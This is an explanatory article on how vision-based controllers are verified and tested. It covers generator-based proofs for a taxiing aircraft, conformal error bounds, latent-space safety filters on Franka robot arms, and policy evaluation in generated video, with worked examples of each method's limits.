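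Proving something about a camera requires specifying which images it might deliver, but nobody can write down the set of all pixel patterns that look like a runway. Katz and colleagues therefore replaced the camera with a second neural network, the *generator*, which produces an image for any position of the aircraft. The generator is the sensor model, and the proof covers the images it can produce.

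### Drawing the runway from a position

The team used X-Plane 11, a flight simulator, to collect 10,000 images along a 200 m stretch of runway, with the aircraft up to 11 m from the centre line and turned by up to 30 degrees. The paper's "true" images are therefore simulated too, and neither the training nor the proof uses photographs of a real runway.

The team cropped each image, reduced it to 8 by 16 grey pixels and shifted its brightness to a fixed average. They then trained the generator against a second network, which was trained to distinguish generated images from the simulator's. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's position and heading and two hidden variables, which stand for anything else that changes the image, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.

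This first generator was too complicated for most proof software, so the team trained a smaller network to copy it. The copy produced flawed images when the hidden variables were near the ends of their range. The team cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8, which removed those images from the proof and barely changed how well the generator matched its training images.

### From a range of positions to a range of steering angles

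Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network that takes four numbers (position, heading and the two hidden variables) and returns a steering angle. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Divide all positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 cm wide and half a degree high.
2. For each cell, compute the smallest and largest steering angle that the joined network can return for any position and heading in the cell and any allowed hidden values.
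3. Calculate where the aircraft could be at the next step, and list every cell that this range touches.
4. Mark all cells beyond the runway's edge as possibly unsafe. Then mark every cell from which the aircraft might reach a marked cell, and repeat until no new cells are added.

In step 2, the software carries upper and lower bounds through each layer of the network, so the result holds for every input in the cell, not only for sampled images. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the cell and tries again.

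Step 3 uses a simple model of the aircraft's motion, with position p, heading error θ and steering angle φ:

$$p' = p + v\,\Delta t\,\sin\theta, \qquad \theta' = \theta + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t\,\tan\phi$$

The speed v is 5 m/s and the distance L between the front and back wheels is 5 m, so one degree of steering turns the aircraft by about one degree per second. If the images from one cell could produce steering angles between 1 and 3 degrees, the aircraft's possible headings after one second would span about six cells.

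The proof allows the full range of hidden values at every step, so it covers the case in which the most misleading image appears every time. The random disturbances in the Robotarium simulation rarely produced such a steady error.

The team also followed the reachable cells forwards in time. From any position on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. (Two later papers that re-ran the method give 20 and 22 seconds.)

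### How many starting positions the proof covers

Katz and colleagues show the safe starting cells on a map but give no percentage. The unproven cells on the runway are those where the aircraft is near the edge and pointing outwards. Some of these starts are hopeless even with perfect eyesight. The controller receives one image per second and steers by

$$\phi = -0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta$$

with p in metres and the angles in degrees. If the aircraft starts 1 m from the edge (p = 9) and points 20 degrees outwards, the controller steers back by 15.5 degrees. One second later the aircraft has drifted 1.04 m sideways and left the runway.

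ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, repeated the analysis with a modified method and counted the cells. At one image per second, they verified 90 per cent of the state space. They don't say whether this includes the strips beyond the runway's edge, which make up about a tenth of the grid. If it did, about 99 per cent of starts on the runway would have to be safe, but by the calculation above, roughly 4 per cent cannot be. The 90 per cent therefore probably refers to starts on the runway.

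The verified share fell to 76 per cent at ten images per second and to zero at a hundred, even though steering more often should make the aircraft safer. The share fell because the calculation rounds up to whole cells. In a hundredth of a second, the aircraft moves at most 2.5 cm sideways, much less than the width of a cell, but if any part of that movement crosses into the next cell, the calculation counts the whole cell as reachable. After many such steps, the reachable cells extend beyond the runway. The check therefore often blocks cells that are safe.

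A method that treats steering as continuous avoids much of this and verified 84 per cent. However, it replaces the network with simple linear formulas plus an allowance for error, and for about 80 per cent of cells the available software could not determine whether the allowance was large enough. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes this question among its benchmarks.

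### Images outside the proof

For each cell marked safe, the proof shows that the modelled aircraft stays on the runway as long as every image it receives is one the generator can produce for its current position and heading with hidden values between −0.8 and 0.8.

Katz and colleagues leave other weather and other times of day to future work. Many ordinary conditions may therefore lie outside:

- A shadow with a sharp edge can resemble a painted line. Fixing the average brightness cancels an even dimming of the image, but not a shadow across half of it.
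- A wet surface reflects the sky and can hide the markings.
- Worn paint removes parts of the lines that the network relies on.
- Dirt on the lens covers the same pixels in every image, so the resulting error does not average out.

Under the steering formula, if the network always places the aircraft 3 m too far to the right, the controller stops correcting only when the aircraft is 3 m left of the centre line. The runway extends 10 m to each side, so the aircraft would stay on it, but 7 m from the left edge instead of 10 m.

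To measure how well the generator matches the simulator, the team searched for the closest image it could draw to each training image, given the same position and heading. They used Euclidean distance, scaled so that turning one pixel from white to black counts as 1. In the chosen generator's worst match, the runway's edge line was at a slightly different angle. The measure also revealed that a rejected version had learned to draw only the gaps between the centre-line dashes. Because the comparison used only training images, it gives little evidence of how well the generator matches new ones. The team also simulated taxiing from nine starting positions, and the aircraft followed similar paths with the simulator's images and with generated ones.

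*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* turns closeness into a formal assumption. That paper (2025) writes h(s, ω) for the camera's image in state s under conditions ω, and g(s, z) for the generated image with hidden variables z:

$$\sup_{s,\omega}\ \inf_z\ \|h(s,\omega)-g(s,z)\| \le \varepsilon$$

In words, for every state and every set of conditions, some generated image is within a distance ε of the real one. No finite collection of photographs can establish this for all conditions.

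A neural network can also respond strongly to a small change in an image, so the proof doesn't necessarily hold for a real image that is close to a generated one. Katz and colleagues cite earlier work that found sequences of image noise capable of steering an aircraft off the runway. To extend the proof to nearby images, engineers would also need a limit on how much the steering angle can change as the image changes. If it changes by at most 2 degrees per unit of distance between images and ε is 0.5, widening every steering range by 1 degree in each direction would cover the real images but leave fewer cells verified.

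### When a known share of images falls outside

Suppose engineers have made that correction, and photographs from a real runway show that a share q of images still lies too far from anything the generator can draw. A 16-second run at one image per second uses 16 images, and the proof applies only if all of them are covered. If the images are independent, the probability of that is

$$(1-q)^{16}$$

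Images from the same run are rarely independent. Adding up the chances for the 16 images and subtracting the total from 1 gives a lower limit, 1 − 16q, that holds however the images are related.

| Share of images outside | Runs fully covered, if images are independent | Runs fully covered, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| 1% | 85% | 84% |
| 5% | 44% | 20% |

A generator that covers 99 per cent of images thus gives a guarantee for only about 85 per cent of runs. The other runs may still stay on the runway, but the proof does not apply to them. Guaranteeing 99 per cent of runs would require q to be at most 0.0625 per cent. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 4,800 independent photographs, all covered by the generator, according to the sampling bound from the previous section.

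The average can also hide where the gaps are. If the uncovered 1 per cent consists of all the images taken on wet days, no run on a wet day is covered.

### Narrower and wider sets of images

Later work has made the proofs tighter, but they still cover only generated images. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) analysed two control steps at once, which reduces the rounding. For the same aircraft and generator, the region where the aircraft ends up shrank from 661 cells to 240. They state that safety on generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world.

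They also studied a car that brakes for an obstacle, again with a generator in place of the camera. Of 10,000 starting cells, they proved 2,669 safe, found 3,463 unsafe and left 3,868 undecided. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, settled the undecided cells in about 1,030 hours on a graphics processor. All but one turned out to be safe for the generated images.

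Akinwande and colleagues also built a new generator whose hidden variables are physical quantities, such as lighting, each with a stated range. Engineers can see which conditions a proof over those ranges covers, which they cannot do when the range is ±0.8 on an unnamed variable. On taxiing images kept out of training, the new generator's typical pixel error was 0.032, against 0.041 for the 2021 generator used in the proof. Readers cannot tell from these averages what share of images the generator misses. The test images were again simulated, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee links their generator to the camera it replaces.

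In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) instead remove the hidden variables. They argue that variables without physical meaning need wide ranges, which add images no camera would take and make the proof's bounds too loose. Their generator draws one image per state, and its training penalises any difference in the controller's response to generated and original images. In tests on a braking car and three simple control tasks, the computed ranges of safety scores were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with the older kind of generator. But a real camera returns different images from the same position in sun and in rain, and a proof that covers one image per position leaves out nearly all of that variation.

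The proof software can also restrict the controller. For colour images of the braking task, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the original perception network with one that was easier to analyse. Its average distance error was 0.38 m, against 0.17 m for the original, so the proof applies to a less accurate system.

### Error bounds that vary with position

Another approach drops the generator and bounds only the perception network's error. This requires labelled data, meaning images for which the true position is known. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025), the test case is Mountain Car, a simulated car too weak to drive straight up a hill, which has to gain speed by first rolling back up the opposite slope. The network reads the car's position from blurred images, and its error depends strongly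 on where the car is. The method works in four steps:

1. Record many complete runs with the true and estimated positions.
2. Divide the track into regions, and note the largest error of each run in each region.
3. Use conformal prediction to set an error bound for each region.
4. Compute every position the car could reach if the error took any value within the bound for its current region.

A total failure rate of 5 per cent, split across seven regions, allows each region to fail in only 0.7 per cent of runs. A finite bound requires at least 139 runs at that rate, and the team used 1,500. Using separate regions means that poor images in one no longer inflate the bounds in the others. The widest range of reachable positions was 0.115 on a track 1.8 units long, compared with 0.225 for a method whose bounds vary with time.

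Part of that advantage came from the competing method's settings. A follow-up paper, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025), gave that method more data for tuning, and its widest range fell to 0.177. The position-based method still did better, and its bounds held for 95.2 per cent of 2,000 new runs, close to the intended 95 per cent. However, it took 256 hours to compute, compared with 48 for the competing method.

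The follow-up also tested a tenth-scale racing car that uses lidar to turn a corner. The computed range of positions stayed at least 20.95 cm from the walls, compared with 19.99 cm for the best time-based result. The gain of about 1 cm is small, but the new bounds also held more often, in 97.5 per cent of test runs compared with 94.7 per cent.

The method does not require simulated images. An operator could record images from a real aircraft's camera together with precise satellite positions and use the measured errors directly, including those caused by a dirty lens. Neither study did this, and Waite and colleagues leave the step from simulated to deployed systems to future work. The bounds would hold only for runs like the recorded ones, so covering wet runways would require recordings made on wet runways. The recordings must also come from the controller under test, because a controller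 that steers differently takes the aircraft to other positions, where the error may be larger.

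## Safety filters that predict what the camera will see

The taxiing controller estimates two numbers from each image, and its safety rule limits one of them. There is no such number to limit when a robot handles an open bag of sweets. Anyone can see in a photograph that the sweets have spilled, but engineers would struggle to write equations for the soft bag, its contents and the gripper, or to define a distance from spilling. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a safety filter that uses camera recordings to learn how these objects behave and how close the sweets are to spilling.

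Their *latent safety filter* combines several neural networks:

- An encoder compresses the camera images into a list of numbers, the *latent state* z.
- A world model predicts the latent state that would follow a proposed action.
- A classifier gives each latent state a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if the state is a visible failure and positive otherwise.
- A value function V(z) estimates whether the robot can still avoid failure from that state.
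- A fallback controller chooses the action that leads to the highest value.

The filter works with predicted latent states and does not need to render the images they represent. One learned predictor therefore replaces the simulator, the sensor model and the perception software.

### An action with no safe continuation

If a robot yanks the closed end of the bag upwards, a spill may be inevitable while all the sweets are still inside. The margin describes only the present, so it is still positive. The value also depends on what can happen next:

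$$V(z)=\min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z_a)\right\}$$

Here z_a is the predicted latent state after action a. The value of a state is the smaller of its present margin and the best value that any next action can reach. Taking the smaller number keeps the worst margin, so a later recovery can't cancel out a spill. Using the best next value assumes the robot reacts as well as it can. If the world model is right, a negative value means even the best reaction ends in failure.

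As a hypothetical example, suppose the robot can either yank the bag or lift it slowly. After a yank, it can stop or tilt the bag back. These are the predicted margins, assuming the best available action at step 3:

| Step | Yank, then stop | Yank, then tilt back | Lift slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0.4 |

The filter calculates values from the last step back to the first. Stopping after the yank has a value of −0.6, the smaller of 0.2 and −0.6. Tilting the bag back has a value of −0.3. The state just after the yank takes the better of these two values, −0.3, although its own margin is 0.5. The slow lift has a value of 0.4. A one-step check would rank the yank above the slow lift, but the filter blocks the yank because every continuation ends in a spill.

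A real task has no fixed last step from which to work backwards. Nakamura and colleagues therefore trained the value function by reinforcement learning (trial and error), using only the world model's predictions. To make the training converge, they added a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$V(z)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z)+\gamma\min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z_a)\right\}$$

The discount makes distant failures look milder. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the margin stays at 0.5 until an unavoidable failure, when it drops to −0.3. The value is −0.22 one step before the failure, but +0.03 five steps before it, which looks safe. In the robot-arm experiments, the filter cleared an action only if the predicted value exceeded 0.3 or 0.4, and this threshold has to compensate for such errors too.

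### Toppled blocks and spilled sweets

The team first tested the filter on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. Working from images, the filter missed 1.4 per cent of the unsafe states and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of the safe ones. In tests from 250 starting states where a collision was avoidable, the filter's fallback controller avoided it 240 times, compared with 246 for a controller that knew the car's true position.

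In the next test, a simulated arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. The arm could touch and tilt them, so a rule against contact would have been too strict. In one recorded run, the value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

The team ran 50 starting positions with each check, including an older method that estimates the risk of failure and blocks actions above a chosen limit:

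| Check | Safe lifts | Blocks toppled | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk estimate, limit 0.10 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk estimate, limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

For the real-robot experiment, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 runs of a Franka arm handling an open bag of Skittles, including 150 deliberate spills. They also trained a controller on demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it lifted the bag by the wrong end. This controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four involved a single sweet. If the filter had no effect, a difference this large would occur less than 3 per cent of the time.

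A good controller dropped one sweet in 15 runs with the filter and one in 15 without it. The filter therefore did not obstruct the controller, but a controller that grasps the bag safely produces few commands that are hard to classify.

The filter ran 15 times a second on this arm, but more elaborate versions can be too slow. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a mode that generates 200 candidate actions and chooses the acceptable one closest to the proposed action. This mode takes more than four times the 50 milliseconds allotted to it. The simulator pauses until the filter finishes, so the delay does not affect the published results, but a moving robot might not be able to pause.

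### Predictions for unfamiliar actions

Nakamura and colleagues also replayed a recorded spill with bags that were not in the filter's training data. The filter prevented spills with Skittles bags of other colours, and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with ordinary and peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. The team suspects that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar to those in training, but the world model could not predict how they would move.

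*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) distinguishes hallucinations in the encoder, in the predicted dynamics and in the decoder that turns latent states back into images. The M&M's failures probably belong to the dynamics. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives a clearer example. A simulated car had to avoid a region that it never entered in the training recordings. When the world model had to predict a drive into that region, the predicted car jumped back out to a safe place. A value function trained on such predictions learns to rate the region as harmless.

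Missing data can also cause false blocks. When Nakamura and colleagues omitted right turns from the car's training data, the filter flagged states from which only a right turn would avoid the obstacle.

To recognise unfamiliar actions, Seo and colleagues trained five or ten additional networks on the same recordings, each from a different random start. Each network predicts the next latent state as a bell curve, with a centre and a width. Where the recordings contain many similar actions, the networks learn to make similar predictions. Elsewhere nothing forces them to agree, so their predictions tend to differ. The team measures the disagreement u as

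$$u = H\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k\right)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(f_k)$$

where f_k is the prediction of network k and H measures how spread out a prediction is. The first term is the spread of all the predictions combined, and the second is the average spread of the individual ones. Subtracting removes the randomness that every network expects, such as sensor noise.

Suppose two networks predict positions for a block that are 4 cm apart. If each bell curve has a standard deviation of 1 cm, u is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two curves of equal width. If each has a standard deviation of 4 cm, u is only 0.12, because errors of that size are already likely under both curves.

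The filter treats any predicted step with u above a threshold ε as a failure:

$$\tilde\ell = \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\varepsilon-u)\right\}$$

Here κ is a positive scaling constant. The value recursion uses this new margin, so the filter also blocks familiar actions that would leave the robot with only unfamiliar ways to continue.

The software sets the threshold using held-out recordings of familiar behaviour. For each run, it finds a level of disagreement that all but a small share of the steps stay below. It then uses conformal calibration to choose a threshold that covers most new runs. This limits how often the filter flags familiar steps as unfamiliar, which is one cause of false blocks. It does not limit false clearances, because that would require a representative sample of what the robot has never encountered, and nobody has one.

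The choice of threshold can greatly affect how many unsafe states a filter recognises. In a car test whose training data contained no failures, the calibrated filter recognised 95 per cent of unsafe states and 93 per cent of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it recognised to 43 per cent.

In a larger simulated test with 1,000 starting positions, an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three. The arm failed in 41 per cent of runs without a filter, 30 per cent with the original filter and 20 per cent with the new one. The new filter left 8 per cent of runs unfinished, compared with 1 per cent for the original. A variant that did not separate disagreement from expected noise failed slightly less often, in 18 per cent of runs, but left 28 per cent unfinished.

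The team also tested the filter on a real Franka arm playing Jenga, and replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower fell less often with the new filter than with the original one. Because every sequence had ended in collapse, this comparison measures how often the filters miss dangers but not how often they stop safe actions. In a separate demonstration, a person steering the arm could still carefully tilt and pull out blocks.

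### When the networks agree on a wrong answer

Networks trained on the same recordings can all learn the same error. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on 1,500 drives by a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Disagreement among the networks stayed low inside the zone because they had all learned the old speed. Both the original filter and the one based on disagreement acted too late, and the car crashed. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be familiar but still biased.

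Wan and colleagues class latent safety filters among the checks that rely on signals from the robot's own model, which share this weakness.

Cao and Bansal instead use the prediction errors that the robot observes as it moves. After each step, their filter compares the predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the new image. It uses recent errors to set a radius q around the next prediction ẑ, and judges the action by the worst value within that radius:

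$$\bar V(\hat z)=\min_{\|z-\hat z\|\le q}V(z)$$

When the car entered the slippery zone, the errors grew, the radius widened, and the filter steered away in time. The paper reports fewer failures on real hardware as well.

The radius adapts after each hit or miss, where a miss is an error larger than the current radius. Suppose the target miss rate is 10 per cent of steps and the adaptation rate is 0.05. Each miss lowers the permitted miss rate by 4.5 percentage points, which widens the radius, and each hit raises it by 0.5 points, so nine hits balance one miss. With these settings, the basic method guarantees only that the observed miss rate after 200 steps is within 9.5 points of the target. Cao and Bansal also cap the radius to avoid excessive caution, and their guarantee for the capped version assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs. The guarantee covers prediction errors,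 not crashes, and the filter can respond to an error only after observing it.

### Heat and rice that a colour camera can't see

A filter can also fail because its sensors do not detect the hazard. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (first released as *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*) compares sensors in two experiments with a real Franka arm.

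In the first experiment, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and the filter had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72°C. With a colour camera and an infrared camera, it did so in all 20 trials. With the colour camera alone, it left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20. The colour-only filter often intervened well before the wax overheated, but its fallback controller had not learned that lifting the pan would help.

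Accuracy hid much of this weakness because most of the images showed wax at a safe temperature. A simple classifier correctly judged whether the wax was too hot in 87 per cent of colour images and 97 per cent of infrared ones. The researchers estimated, however, that a colour image removed only 22 per cent of the uncertainty about the safety label, compared with 80 per cent for an infrared image.

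The team then trained another world model to predict infrared images from colour ones. The filter using this model had only the colour camera at run time, and it lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It could not measure the heat, so it intervened earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with both cameras.

In the second experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A colour camera shows a spill once it happens but can't show whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour model put the chance of a spill below 20 per cent for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once.

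The researchers then calibrated both filters to accept about 12 per cent of spilling movements, and tested each with 50 full and 50 empty bottles:

| Sensors | Full bottles poured | Empty bottles tilted fully |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 14% | 18% |
| Colour camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Calibration gave the two filters the same rate of false clearances, so the missing sensor increased false blocks instead. The colour filter stopped 82 per cent of the harmless movements because it could barely tell an empty bottle from a full one.

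Some hidden factors are hard to measure with sensors. For instance, when a robot slides a fried egg off a spatula, the result depends partly on how much oil is under the egg. The original value recursion can average over the possible outcomes. If half of them have a value of 1.0 and half −0.1, the average is 0.45, which exceeds a threshold of 0.4 even though half the attempts fail.

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) replaces this average with the worst plausible outcome. Its filter searches a calibrated set of alternative predictions and excludes those unlike anything in the training data, since an unrestricted search could find an unrealistic failure for almost any action. On a real Franka arm, the method reduced the failure rate from 44 to 13 per cent. However, the world model can represent the effect of oil only if its training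 recordings include different outcomes of the same movement.

### A visible block that the encoder leaves out

An encoder can lose even a clearly visible hazard when it compresses the image. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) simulated a ball in a maze with a movable block. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other.

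The world model's encoder had learned to predict the next latent state, and it discarded information about the block. The filter treated both scenes in every pair the same way, rejecting both pushes in 484 pairs and allowing both in 116. A better classifier could not solve this problem, because its input would be practically the same for both scenes.

Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of training the encoder, with each filter calibrated to accept 2 per cent of all hazards:

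| Encoder | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions blocked | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model's own | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three filters came close to the 2 per cent target overall. The first accepted 15.3 per cent of the hazards caused by the block, but its overall rate stayed near the target because walls caused most of the collisions and it handled those well. The separate encoder did much better with the block, but 6 per cent of its runs ended against a wall, compared with 1 per cent for the world model's own encoder.

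### Wrong failure labels

All these filters learn what counts as a failure from labelled examples. Nakamura and colleagues labelled the Skittles recordings by hand. The wax labels came from the average brightness of the infrared image, so an image with a small hot spot could be labelled safe. In the rice experiment, a spill meant more than five grains, so dropping four would not have counted as a failure.

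Labelling software can be wrong too. Mootz and colleagues trained their networks on labels that left out collisions during a push and included only those that happened while the ball was braking afterwards. They corrected the labels before evaluating the filters, so their results include the effect of training on the faulty labels.

If the same mistake affects training, calibration and testing, testing will not detect it. Suppose the labels miss one spill in ten, and a filter is calibrated to accept 2 per cent of labelled spills but also accepts all the unlabelled ones. Its measured false-clearance rate is 2 per cent, but it accepts 11.8 per cent of real spills. More recordings labelled the same way would make the 2 per cent estimate more precise without correcting the error.

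The definition of failure can also change after training. A standard latent safety filter needs a new value function for each new rule. *AnySafe* (2025) instead lets a user supply an image of the failure at run time, and the filter avoids latent states that are similar enough to it. This could work for spilled rice, but a colour photograph would be a poor definition of overheated wax because it doesn't show temperature.

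## Testing robot policies in generated video, and correcting the result with real trials

A latent safety filter judges each action from compressed predictions without generating images, but testing a robot over a whole task requires images because each movement depends on what the cameras see after the last one. A robot's *policy* is the program that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) ran policies inside video generated by Veo 2, the company's video model, and compared the outcomes with more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

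### Eight seconds of generated video

The robot has two arms and four cameras. The team trained Veo further on recordings of robots, so that it accepts the current camera images together with a sequence of future arm positions. It then generates the images that the cameras would record if the arms moved through those positions. All four views are tiles of a single frame, which helps to keep them consistent with one another. A test runs as follows:

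1. The policy receives the starting images and an instruction, such as putting the red grapes into a compartment of a box.
2. It chooses its next movements, planning one second at a time.
3. Veo generates the images that should follow.
4. The policy reads those images and chooses again, until the video is eight seconds long.
5. A person watches the video and marks it as a success or a failure.

The team tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typos or were in another language. The predicted success rates ranked the versions accurately and rose roughly in line with the real rates but were too low.

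Because the video underestimated success, more runs must have failed only in the video than only in reality. But the underestimate does not limit how many failed only in reality. An underestimate of 10 percentage points could mean that 10 per cent of runs failed only in the video and none only in reality, or that 25 per cent failed only in the video and 15 per cent only in reality.

### Objects and hazards added by editing

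To test the policies in unfamiliar scenes, the team had an image editor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, change a photograph from the overhead camera to match a written description. Another specially trained version of Veo 2 generated matching views for the other three cameras. The team then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects and ran the policies there too.

They changed the scene in four ways: a coloured cloth as the background, a small soft toy on the table, a large soft toy, and an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the generated video correctly predicted that the toys would affect performance least and the unfamiliar object most. The policy often reached for a familiar object instead, such as a banana when it was told to put a pink brush in a bowl.

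Across these changes, the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but this was based on only four pairs of numbers. Four unrelated pairs would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in seven. The team also measured errors in the ranking. For each condition, they took the largest difference in real success rate between it and any condition ranked in the wrong order relative to it in the video predictions. The average across conditions was 0.06, which is what a single swapped pair would give if their real success rates were 12 percentage points apart.

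The same editing can put a hazard in front of the robot without endangering anybody. The team generated scenes in which the danger depended on how the policy would act, so that reading the instruction alone could not reveal it. Choromanski and colleagues describe two unsafe behaviours that appeared in the video and then occurred again with real props:

- Told "Quick, grab the red block!", the robot touched a person's hand beside the block.
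- Told to close a laptop, it did so with a pair of scissors lying inside.

These examples show that generated video can reveal real dangers. They do not give a detection rate, which would require knowing how many dangerous behaviours the video missed. The published results also omit the share of predicted dangers that did not occur on the real robot.

### From a policy to a single command

The DeepMind system evaluates a policy over many runs so that engineers can choose between versions. To check a single command, it would have to generate a video from the robot's current camera images and score it before the arms moved. This policy plans one second at a time, so unless the robot can wait, generating and scoring the video would have to take about a second in total. A person could not score videos that fast. Choromanski and colleagues plan to use automatic scoring and faster video generation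 in later versions.

One video might not be enough either, because Veo starts from random noise and can produce different videos from the same command. A check would need a rule for when nine videos end well and the tenth ends with a broken screen.

A safety check based on generated video would also need its rates of false clearance and false block measured in paired runs. Veo still makes mistakes that could change the check's result. It has difficulty generating contact with small objects, and in one video a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Eight-second videos may also be too short to show the consequences of a command, such as a badly placed glass falling over later.

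### Whether a generated run ends as the real one would

Wan and colleagues use the term *outcome preservation* for the requirement that a generated run succeed or fail as the real one does. A video can meet this requirement despite blurred textures and a slightly wrong arm path, while one that looks perfect can fail it by showing a cup standing upright that the real robot would have knocked over.

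Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, built a benchmark around this requirement. It contains 2,989 recorded robot runs from eight tasks, about half of them by human operators and half by policies. More than 100 teams entered video models in a public contest, and people compared the generated runs with the real ones on this scale:

| Score | Same outcome as the real run | Quality of the video |
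|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | High |
| 2 | Yes | Flawed |
| 1 | No | High |
| 0 | No | Very poor |

The ratings cover 324,000 short video segments, joined into complete runs of about 20 to 30 segments each. That makes roughly 11,000 to 16,000 runs, and three people rated each one.

It is hard to tell from an average of these scores how often outcomes were preserved. A model could average 2 because every run scored 2, with all outcomes preserved, or because half the runs scored 3 and half scored 1, with only half preserved.

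Ma and colleagues also trained a language model to score the videos automatically. On more than 5,000 videos, it gave the same score as people for 87.8 per cent and came within one point for 99.2 per cent. The second figure can overstate agreement about the outcome, because a score of 2 means the outcome was preserved and a 1 means it was wrong. The model agreed with people about the outcome for between 87.8 and 99.2 per cent of videos, depending on which scores it confused.

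The team's own video model, GigaWorld-1, scored 14.9 per cent higher than the best general-purpose model tested. But that figure is an average of six measures of the video, such as image quality and how closely the arm follows the recorded path. None directly records whether the outcome was right.

Ma and colleagues compared generated and real success rates on four tasks, including folding paper boxes and putting a banana in a basket. The contest models they used for comparison often overestimated success because their videos looked plausible even when the policy had acted badly. GigaWorld-1's rates were closer to the real ones, though the paper still lists overestimating success in cases where contact leads to failure as an unsolved problem. DeepMind's simulator underestimated success, so engineers can't assume that generated video always errs in the same direction.

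Some common measures of video quality favoured worse simulators. Models with steadier backgrounds tended to receive lower scores from people, with a correlation of −0.45. A model can keep the background perfectly steady by generating a still picture that ignores every command.

How closely the generated video follows a command also depends on how the command enters the model. Ma and colleagues trained versions of one small video model that received commands in different ways, and measured how closely the generated arm followed the real arm's path on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.16 without any command, and the same when the command was a separate input that the network could consult (cross-attention). Drawing the planned gripper positions and camera geometry as images, lined up with the video being generated, raised the score to 0.35. A video model can thus receive a command that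 has little effect on the video it generates, as Oefinger and colleagues found with driving models.

Errors also build up because each generated segment is the starting point for the next. Ma and colleagues gave one model a memory of the first frame and of earlier motion, which helped considerably. Even so, over a 40-second run, its FID, the image-quality score used earlier for driving scenes, rose from 41 in the first eight seconds to 122 in the last eight (lower is better).

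### A correct ranking with wrong individual results

A simulator can rank policies perfectly and still be useless for clearing individual runs. Suppose engineers test three policies, each in 100 paired runs. The simulator gets every success rate exactly right, but for any one policy, its result in a run is unrelated to what the real robot does in that run:

| Policy | Real successes | Simulated successes | Real failures | Real failures simulated as successes |
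|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 20 | 16 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 40 | 24 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 60 | 24 |

The correlation between simulated and real success rates is exactly 1. Yet if the robot used policy A and carried out only the 80 runs that succeeded in simulation, 16 of them (20 per cent) would fail, the same rate as with no check. The simulator would also block 16 runs that would have succeeded.

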